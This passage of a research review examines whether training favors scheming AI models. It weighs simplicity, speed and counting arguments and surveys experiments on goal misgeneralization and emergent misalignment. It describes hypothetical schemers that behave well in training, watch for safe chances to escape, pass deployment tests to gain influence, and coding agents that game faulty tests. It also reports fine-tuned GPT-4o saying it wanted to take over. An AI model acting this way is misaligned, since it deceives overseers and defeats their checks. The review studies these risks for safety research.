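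He estimates how many parameters a simpler goal could free up, starting with how many a concept such as honesty takes. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that he takes to have about a trillion parameters, seems to represent many such concepts. If it represents at least 10,000 and uses at most 1% of its parameters for them, each takes at most a million parameters on average. A schemer whose goal took a single parameter would then free up at most a millionth of the network.

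The real saving is probably far smaller, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty to know what its developers reward and do well in training. It saves only on turning that concept into a goal.

Hubinger describes this step as adding a pointer, an instruction to pursue whatever the world model stores in a certain place. Carlsmith supposes that the model has $2^{50}$ concepts, about a million billion. A separate label for each one takes 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, pointing to the intended goal costs at most about 50 parameters more than pointing to the simplest alternative:

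$$\frac{50}{10^{12}} = \frac{1}{20\ \text{billion}}$$

of a trillion-parameter model. The estimate assumes that the network labels its concepts efficiently and that the intended goal has a label of roughly average length. Carlsmith doubts that real networks work much like a database with labels, and he offers the number only as a rough guide.

Whether 50 parameters matter depends on how training favors simplicity. They are a negligible share of the network's capacity. But if each extra bit halves a goal's probability, as in the coding theorem for random programs, 50 extra bits make a goal about $10^{15}$ times less likely. Hubinger's calculations in bits rely on a preference of this kind, while Carlsmith does not assume one.

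Weight decay does not obviously make training favor simpler goals. With $\lambda = 0.1$, 50 extra weights of size 0.01 add only 0.00025 to an L2 penalty, which could tip training toward one goal over another only if both fit the training data almost equally well. Even then, the effect could be small. In Varma and colleagues' theorem with $\kappa = 1.2$, a mechanism whose norm is 1% smaller ends up only about 3% stronger than its competitor. The theorem also assumes that the mechanisms use separate weights, but two goals that use the same world model would share most of their weights.

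Carlsmith also finds the goals that the argument predicts implausible. If training selects strongly for simplicity and the order of learning doesn't matter, a schemer should end up with the simplest long-term goal available, whether or not that goal had anything to do with training. If the simplest goal were maximizing hydrogen, a model trained to collect gold coins should end up trying to maximize hydrogen. A defender could answer that concepts prominent in training are easier to turn into goals. But the intended goal and the reward are prominent in training too, so the same effect would also make non-schemers more likely.

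### The cost of extra reasoning

A schemer has to do some reasoning that other models can skip. Carlsmith lists three tasks: working out that behaving well in training serves its goal, checking whether it can now safely stop behaving well, and, for some schemers, secretly undermining its developers in the meantime. The checking could take a lot of reasoning if developers set traps, since the model would have to tell a real opportunity from a fake one.

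Carlsmith estimates only the computation a schemer uses to decide to behave well. Suppose a network can perform 10,000 sequential steps per input, and this decision takes 10 of them. The schemer then uses 0.1% of its sequential computation to reach a conclusion that the other models don't need. On his earlier estimate, its simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the parameters. He concludes that the extra reasoning probably outweighs the benefit of the simpler goal.

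The two percentages are hard to compare, since losing 0.1% of computation doesn't necessarily hurt performance more than losing 0.0001% of parameters. A model might also do this reasoning in parallel with useful work, or store the conclusion and reuse it. Storing the machinery for the reasoning might also take parameters, which would weaken Hubinger's premise that only the goals differ in complexity. Carlsmith thinks both effects could be negligible compared with larger influences, such as when developers stop training.

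Hubinger agrees that schemers are slower, but he doubts that developers can use this. He argues that a strong preference for fast algorithms would make models generalize badly. His evidence is double descent, in which test error rises and then falls again as networks get larger. In the translation models he cites, test error was worst at about the smallest size that could fit the training data.

A smaller network does less computation and has fewer parameters, so this evidence does not isolate the effect of speed. If the result counts against favoring fast algorithms, it could equally count against favoring algorithms with few parameters. The evidence also concerns the size of the whole network, not how much of a large network one algorithm uses.

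Weight decay does not penalize computation directly, and Jacot's theorem links the two only loosely. Results on weight decay can therefore help estimate the advantage of a simple goal, but they are of little use for estimating the penalty on a schemer's extra reasoning.

### When the order of learning matters

Hubinger's simplicity argument assumes low path dependence, meaning that training reaches much the same solution whatever the network learns first. He leans slightly toward this view, citing evidence that grokking networks eventually reach the exact algorithm and that SGD finds a given function about as often as random sampling does.

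Later results weaken both pieces of evidence. The initial weights could determine whether a modular addition network ended up with the rule, and which sorting mechanism a transformer learned. With very little data and standard initial weights, SGD generalized much better than random sampling.

For high path dependence, Hubinger cites fine-tuning runs of BERT that used the same data but sometimes generalized very differently. In this case, he compares how easily training could reach each kind of model. He starts with a model that has learned proxies, rough substitutes for the intended goal. In one experiment, for example, an agent learned to run to the right in a game whose gold coin was always at the right-hand end. Training could then improve the model in several ways:

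- **Perfecting the proxies** would make the model internally aligned. But this would have to happen before the model understood its training. Hubinger thinks that unlikely, because improving a proxy that is already good brings little extra reward, while learning more about the world brings a lot.
- **Replacing the proxies with a pointer** to the developers' wishes would make it corrigibly aligned. The pointer can be slightly wrong in many ways, just as a duckling may follow the first thing it sees instead of its mother, and training would have to correct each error.
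- **Extending a proxy into the future** would make it a schemer. A model that wants coins for all time, and understands its training, has a reason to do whatever training rewards now.

Hubinger considers the last change the easiest, because it immediately puts to use all of the model's knowledge of what its developers want. Carlsmith questions whether gradient descent could make this change in small steps that each increase the reward.

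This version of the argument depends on whether the model first learns accurate proxies or an understanding of its training. The learning rate and the optimizer can change this order, partly depending on which signal is stronger. But nobody has measured which of the two gives the stronger signal in a goal-directed model, so we don't know even the direction of the effect. The optimizer experiments also have no bearing on the premise that a long-term goal would lead a model to behave well in training.

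Weight decay could matter more once a schemer exists. If the model behaves perfectly whatever its goal is, the loss produces no gradient that would change that goal. Hubinger concludes that only regularization would then change it. Those changes could be large. At a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decoupled decay of 0.1, a weight that receives no gradient shrinks by about 63% in 100,000 steps.

Carlsmith also raises the possibility that regularization might move a schemer from one long-term goal to another. A model that expected this would have less reason to behave well in training, since good behavior would not protect its current goal. But the drift need not lead toward the intended goal. It might also be slight, because the weights that store the goal feed into the reasoning that produces good behavior and so may still receive gradients.

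### Counting models

Another argument compares the number of possible schemers and non-schemers, without claiming that any particular schemer is simple. *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general principle that if there are many more Xs than Ys, X is more likely unless there is a strong reason to expect Y. Almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, but few goals would make a non-schemer do well in training, so there are more possible schemers and training will probably produce one.

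Carlsmith does not accept this version, because it treats training as a random draw. A man who prefers Mexican food may still eat at a Mexican restaurant in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Large odds can also be easier to overcome than they look. If there are $2^{100}$ schemer goals for every other goal, and each training step can rule out half of the remaining schemer goals, then 100 steps are enough to offset the difference. The largest models may train for more than a million steps. However, this requires something in training to work against schemers.

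He gives more weight to a weaker argument. Many different goals would lead to scheming, and he knows of no strong reason why training would avoid them all, so he takes the possibility seriously. He admits this reasoning is informal.

Belrose and Pope (2024) object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks never generalize. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of functions that fit the training data has about 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions are wrong on new problems, yet trained networks generalize. Modular addition is similar. With $P=113$ and 30% of the pairs in training, more than $10^{18{,}000}$ functions fit the training data, and only one is right on every pair.

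Networks can also represent functions that generalize badly. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a network to do badly on new data. The network fitted its training data almost perfectly but got less than 53% of new examples right on a two-way choice, compared with 98.5% after ordinary training.

They also reject the premise that a model has a separate goal. They argue that a general problem solver that could pursue any goal takes more resources to build than behavior specialized for the training tasks, and that an AI system's goals are best understood as a description of its behavior. They put the probability of scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less.

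Hubinger replied in a comment that *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* counts the wrong things. He argued that the count should be of programs and should reflect what training favors. Suppose a rule takes 100 bits to write down. A lookup table takes 200 bits, plus 50 more to set its answers on new inputs. Counting functions favors the table, because those 50 bits allow $2^{50}$ different versions. But in a random string of 250 bits, the rule leaves 150 bits free and the table leaves only 50, so $2^{100}$ times as many strings contain the rule as contain any version of the table. Counting programs therefore predicts that networks generalize.

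Hubinger applies the same method to schemers. Let $a$ be the number of bits needed to specify the intended goal, and $\ell$ the number needed to specify only that the model has some long-term goal. Choosing a particular long-term goal takes another $b$ bits, but if any choice leads to good behavior in training, those bits are free. Schemers are then more common by a factor of

$$\frac{2^{-\ell}}{2^{-a}} = 2^{\,a-\ell}.$$

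With $a=30$, $\ell=20$ and $b=15$, each schemer needs 35 bits and is less likely than the 30-bit model with the intended goal, but schemers as a group are 1,024 times as likely as that model.

Belrose answers that there is no reason to expect calculations about random programs to apply to neural networks. In a separate discussion, he says that networks have a different simplicity bias from the one this theory describes. Hubinger agrees that networks don't follow the theory exactly, but he uses it as a first approximation because networks are also biased toward general patterns over memorized cases.

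The measurements on small networks support Hubinger's criticism of counting functions, since random weights do not produce all functions equally often. Pakman and colleagues regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of the bias toward simple functions. But the measurements also support Belrose's caution, since in some networks this bias was too weak to stop complex functions from dominating. Training adds further biases, so even an exact count of weight settings would not give the probability of each outcome.

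These experiments can therefore show how steeply training favors simple functions, but not whether "some long-term goal" is easier to specify than the intended goal, as Hubinger's conclusion requires.

Belrose and Pope also argue that the known biases of networks point away from scheming. Networks tend to learn functions that change little when their inputs change, while a schemer must change its behavior abruptly when it notices a subtle sign that it can escape. Teney and colleagues' experiments support the general tendency, though its strength varied with the activation function. In a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Carlsmith questions their argument because a schemer's goal stays the same when its actions change, so the argument works only if the bias applies to actions.

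### When training rewards the wrong behavior

The arguments so far mostly compare models that do equally well in training. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that training can favor a simpler, less aligned solution even when only the intended behavior fits the data perfectly. Compressing a finished model to run on a phone or a robot can make this worse, because it gives up some accuracy for a simpler model.

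Strong enough weight decay can favor a mechanism that fits slightly worse but needs smaller weights. This helped in Doshi and colleagues' networks, where the extra weights stored wrong labels, but it would do harm if the extra weights stored exceptions that people care about.

The behavioral selection model, a framework from 2025, considers the reward first and simplicity second. It treats an AI system's behavior as the result of many internal patterns, including motivations, and training strengthens the patterns whose actions earn reward. Consider a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests, some of which are wrong. An agent that tries to do what its developers intended will fail the wrong tests and lose reward. Three other motivations could earn full reward:

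| Motivation | Why it earns full reward | What could favor it over the others |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking reward | It aims at what training measures | It needs less reasoning than scheming |
| Scheming | Good results give the model influence later, which serves its long-term goal | Many different goals would work |
| A patchwork of narrow drives | Each drive suits some of the training situations | Acting on a drive needs little planning |

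The reward can't determine which of the three motivations develops. That depends on all the other influences, which the framework calls priors. They include simplicity, speed, the number of possible goals and habits from imitating human text.

Priors and rewards combine roughly as in Bayesian inference. Suppose the intended motivation starts out 100 times as likely as reward seeking, and each wrong test multiplies those odds by 0.9. After about 44 wrong tests, the two are equally likely. But if reward seeking and scheming always earn the same reward, the odds between them never change. The comparison is inexact because some priors, such as habits from pretraining, fade with enough further training. Training may also stop early, or the model may never try a behavior that would have earned more, so the motivation with the highest reward doesn't always win.

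Weight decay would act as one of the priors. The small-network experiments have the clearest implications for the patchwork, which resembles a lookup table. Each new kind of training situation may require another drive, and so more weight, while a single general motivation can cover every situation. By analogy with the critical dataset size, weight decay and varied training should together favor a general motivation over a patchwork. But the intended goal, seeking reward and scheming are all general, so the analogy gives no reason to expect one over another. Results on weight decay or optimizers also don't affect the framework's main premise, that training strengthens whatever earns reward.

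Developers also select among models after training by testing them and discarding those that behave badly. A test that offers high reward for harmful behavior could expose a model that seeks only reward. A schemer has a reason to pass such tests because it needs the developers to deploy it. Testing can therefore make schemers more likely relative to reward seekers, regardless of how simple their goals are.

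In a later clarification, the framework's proponents stressed that AI systems that behave identically in training can behave very differently afterward. An agent that cheats on coding tests because it has learned a few narrow tricks is unlikely to invent a new way of taking control, while a capable agent that cheats because it seeks reward might. They added that the framework leaves out an AI system's own reflection and deliberation, which may be the main influence on its motivations. They expect motivations to keep changing after training, especially if AI systems gain lasting memories and exchange ideas with one another.

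## Experiments on which goal a trained system learns

Researchers can find out which goal an agent has learned by giving it a choice that never arose in training. Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and training strengthens the ones that lead to reward.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese, which was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still found its way through new mazes but ignored the cheese and went to the corner. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills but pursues a different goal from the one training rewarded. Goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough to teach robust skills, and a proxy goal that matches the intended one in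 training but not afterward. Almost every real task meets both conditions, so they expect the outcome to depend mostly on inductive biases.

In another maze, the reward was a yellow line in a random place. When the agent then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time, which suggests that these networks prefer color to shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents on a simpler version and found a more specific cause than a preference for color. The agents had learned to detect the goal through one of the image's color channels, and the choice of channel was arbitrary. Retraining an agent with only a different random seed could reverse its preference, so one agent's choice is weak evidence about what a training method favors.

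More varied training helped. In the game with a coin at the right-hand end, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere.

### Predicting a goal from the training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether they could predict an agent's preferences from the goals it had trained on. Each goal was an object with one of three colors and one of four shapes. Some agents trained on one goal, and others on two in sequence. The researchers then offered each of 298 agents all 276 pairs of objects, including objects with colors and shapes it had never pursued, in 100 mazes per pair.

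For each of the 108 agents that trained without a distracting second object, every object was given a single score. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs left out of the fit. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, although nothing in training required this.

To predict preferences from training alone, they built a small model. It gives each object a value $V$, and the agent chooses object A over object B with probability $1/(1+e^{-(V_A-V_B)})$ when it reaches one of them. If all values start at zero and an agent trains fully on a goal with features $g$, an object with features $x$ gets the value

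$$V(x) = \frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{x^{\top}Mg}{g^{\top}Mg}.$$

The table $M$ describes how strongly learning one feature raises the value of another, and $\tau$ limits how much the agent comes to value its goal. With the fitted numbers, the formula gives these choices between an object that shares the goal's shape and one that shares its color:

| Training goal | Value of same shape in blue | Value of a red plus sign | Predicted choice |
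|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.90 | 0.42 | Same shape, 62% |
| Red diamond | 0.60 | 1.04 | Same color, 61% |

Shapes generally influenced the agents more than colors did, but the cross had by far the strongest effect, and the diamond had a weaker effect than red. "Color or shape" is therefore too coarse a way to describe a network's preference.

The model also explains why earlier goals persist. A second stage of training changes the agent's values only as far as the new goal requires, so the agent keeps most of its earlier values. If the two goals share a feature, the new goal is already attractive, so the agent learns to value the new goal's other feature much less. Reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences significantly. But a version of the model that ignored the order predicted them almost as well, so path dependence accounted for only a small part of the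 variation.

Brown and Young did not vary the optimizer or the regularization. Every agent used the same network, the same reinforcement learning algorithm (PPO) and a learning rate of 0.0001, and each training history was run with one random seed. The strengths in $M$ may therefore be specific to this network and training method.

### Why rare exceptions may not correct a goal

A few training situations that distinguish the goals may not be enough to teach the intended one, because ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes average reward. Suppose an agent can earn between 0 and 1 per maze, and the cheese is away from the corner in one maze out of 1,000. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 per maze on average, so training puts little pressure on it to change.

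Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that training can produce an agent with the wrong goal if too few training mazes distinguish it from the right one. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training mazes that distinguish the goals, and suppose that training can stop at any behavior whose average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, at least one such behavior pursues the wrong goal in every maze. Suppose also that a share $\beta$ of mazes distinguish the goals after training, and that pursuing the wrong goal can reduce reward by more than $C$ in each of them. The average reward for this behavior is then more than $\beta C$ below the best possible. With $\beta = 1$ and $C = 0.5$, an agent that was almost perfect in training loses more than half of the possible reward range.

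The second theorem concerns regret, the difference between the reward an agent earns in a maze and the most it could have earned there. In minimax regret training, an adversary chooses the mazes with the highest regret and the agent learns to reduce it. An agent that ignores the cheese soon faces mazes with the cheese far from the corner. The theorem shows that any behavior within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward on every mix of mazes. This holds because an agent that sees the whole maze could act perfectly in each one, so the smallest worst-case regret is zero.

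The first theorem shows only that average reward permits the wrong goal. Whether training finds that goal depends on inductive biases, which the theorem leaves out. These biases have much less influence under the second theorem, but it assumes that the adversary can produce the mazes that reveal the wrong goal and that the reward is correct in them.

The researchers tested both kinds of training in three grid-world tasks. With ordinary training, agents reliably learned the right goal only once the share of levels that distinguished the goals reached about 10% in two of the tasks and about 1% in the third. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods succeeded at a 1% share. The best one succeeded in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

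That method used a program that calculated the highest possible reward in each level. No such program exists for most real tasks, so the other versions used the highest reward the agent had earned in the level. With this estimate, the method did worse than ordinary training in a task where the agent collected keys to open chests, because the agent rarely did well by chance in the levels that mattered.

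### Narrow training with broad effects

The closest experiments on language models concern emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Betley and others discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then wrote that it wanted to harm people and take over the world, although the training examples contained only code.

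A model can fit the training data either by writing insecure code and otherwise behaving as before, or by becoming harmful in general. A broadly harmful model does not necessarily have a consistent goal, so these experiments measure something less specific than the maze experiments do. The scores are also less certain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that they can change substantially depending on which AI model grades the answers, and that a common test does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

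In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested 12 open models with two random seeds. They compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became clearly more misaligned with both seeds.

The misalignment usually appeared late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, the researchers could stop training before the misalignment became statistically significant and keep at least 90% of the model's progress in learning to write insecure code. For GPT-4o, they instead cut the learning rate to 3% of its default, which reduced the alignment gap from 2.38 to 0.56 points on a ten-point scale and kept 97.7% of task performance.

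The lower learning rate may have had the same effect as stopping early, since it moves the weights less in the same number of steps. Early stopping also failed when the training data contained reckless medical advice. All 12 models became broadly misaligned, on average after 39% of their progress on the task, and none could keep 90% of that progress without becoming misaligned. The medical data were much closer to the test questions about harm, which may explain why early stopping failed with them.

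### Twenty-nine learning schedules

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a training schedule that would fit the narrow data without causing broad misalignment. They tried 29 schedules on one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and one dataset of risky financial advice. Some schedules lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve, with or without restarts, while others raised and lowered it repeatedly. The schedules also varied in warmup length.

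They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score. The table gives the largest score advantage in any such pair, on a scale of 100, for questions designed to elicit harmful answers:

| Test questions | Advantage in alignment | Advantage in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 14.4 | 15.7 |
| 50 | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| 320 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

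The 29 runs form 406 pairs, so the largest difference between two runs can be large by chance when each score is based on few questions. This difference nearly disappeared with more questions, and it was about 4 points on 200 everyday questions. Runs with lower training loss generally had worse alignment scores, and the correlation between loss and alignment was 0.84 on the 320 questions.

This result is good evidence that these schedules did not produce a much safer model at the same training loss, but it does not rule out that such a model exists. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Soligo and others that compared a narrow solution with the broad one on measures of efficiency and stability and found the broad one much easier to reach. The schedules may therefore have missed an available solution.

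The learning rate schedules may also have been too similar to lead to different solutions. In the examples shown, the loss curves for the cosine schedules differed early on but converged, and the curves for the cyclic schedules stayed close together at a given learning rate. The researchers could not tell whether the runs had reached the same minimum or different minima with the same problem.

All the runs used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The schedule experiment did not compare optimizers or weight decay strengths. A null result for schedules is weak evidence about the effect of either, particularly since optimizers differed at similar training loss in the earlier experiments on spurious features.

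The correlation with loss may also help explain why Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment appeared after the model learned the task. They measured learning by how insecure the model's code had become, which can level off while the loss keeps falling, just as a network's margins can grow after its accuracy reaches 100%.

### Blocking the features that carry misalignment

A penalty on particular internal features can prevent broad misalignment, at least for a while. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give bad financial advice. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a layer's activity into many separate features, to compare the original model with a misaligned copy. From the features that had changed, they chose 20 that could cause misalignment when strengthened in the original and reduce it when reversed in the copy.

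They then trained the original again with a penalty on these features. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty was

$$\lambda\,\max(0,\ z-z_{\text{base}})^2,$$

where $z$ is the strength of the feature in the model during training and $z_{\text{base}}$ is its strength in the original. The penalty is zero unless training pushes the feature in the harmful direction. Without it, 40% of answers on other subjects were misaligned after one pass through the data. With $\lambda = 1{,}000$, the share fell to 21%, and with $\lambda = 100{,}000$ it fell to 2.8%, although 12% of answers were then incoherent.

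The same 20 features also worked for other kinds of bad advice and for insecure code. Averaged over six subjects, an intermediate penalty cut misalignment by 93% and lowered performance on the narrow task by about 4%. A more general penalty, which kept the model's outputs close to those of the original, gave a worse trade-off.

When training continued for more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. To test whether the layers after the penalized one had learned to work around the penalty, Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze those layers, but misalignment still returned. Misalignment disappeared when they replaced the penalized layer's activity with the original model's while the trained model wrote its answer. The harmful signal was therefore already present at that layer, in features the penalty did not cover. A new search found some of these features, and penalizing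 them as well kept misalignment lower.

Penalizing one mechanism gave an advantage to others that could do the same job, much as selective weight decay did in the experiments on copying and recall. This effect would not have shown up in a test after one pass.

Blocking can also remove too much. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports removing a set of directions associated with personas, the characters a model can play, from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning. This eliminated misaligned answers, but the model's adherence to the narrow task also fell from 90% to zero. Removing the same directions from the weight gradients instead left the misalignment rate at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the change. The two experiments trained different sets of weights, so they are not exactly comparable, but they show that restricting weight updates can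 fail to restrict the targeted behavior.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to vary weight decay or the optimizer and directly measure an agent's learned goal or a language model's broad misalignment. Researchers have compared optimizers in reinforcement learning for language models. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) found that SGD matched or beat AdamW on tasks with checkable answers while changing far fewer weights. *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) compared Muon and AdamW on long tasks with rare rewards. These results concern performance and weight updates, not whether the optimizers lead to different goals.

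Researchers could start with the cheese mazes, training agents with SGD, Adam and Muon at several strengths of weight decay. Every run should use the same network, starting weights and mazes. They would need to tune the learning rate for each optimizer and compare agents at equal training reward. In the test mazes, they should measure navigation separately from the choice of goal, since strong decay could make agents worse at navigating. They could also vary the share of training mazes with the cheese away from the corner, to see whether some settings need fewer of these mazes to produce the right goal.

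Researchers would need about 90 agents per setting, each trained from a different random seed, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% in the share that pursue the cheese. Some runs should start from agents that already pursue the cheese or the corner, as Varma and colleagues did with networks that already had the rule. Those runs would show whether a setting changes which goal forms first or which goal lasts.

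In language models, the effect of weight decay depends on the fine-tuning method. With LoRA, decay shrinks the added matrices, which pulls the model back toward its original behavior. When all the weights are trainable, decay pulls every weight toward zero, including those responsible for the original behavior. A fair test of weight decay should include both methods, along with decay toward the original weights.

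The runs would also have to be longer, or the decay much stronger, than in the schedule study. At a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decoupled decay of 0.1, 300 steps shrink a weight by only 0.03%, so finding no effect in such a short run would be almost no evidence about how decay affects goals. The comparison should match training loss, include harmless data as a control and use several graders. It should also continue well after the model has learned the narrow task, since misalignment in the blocking experiment returned only with further training.
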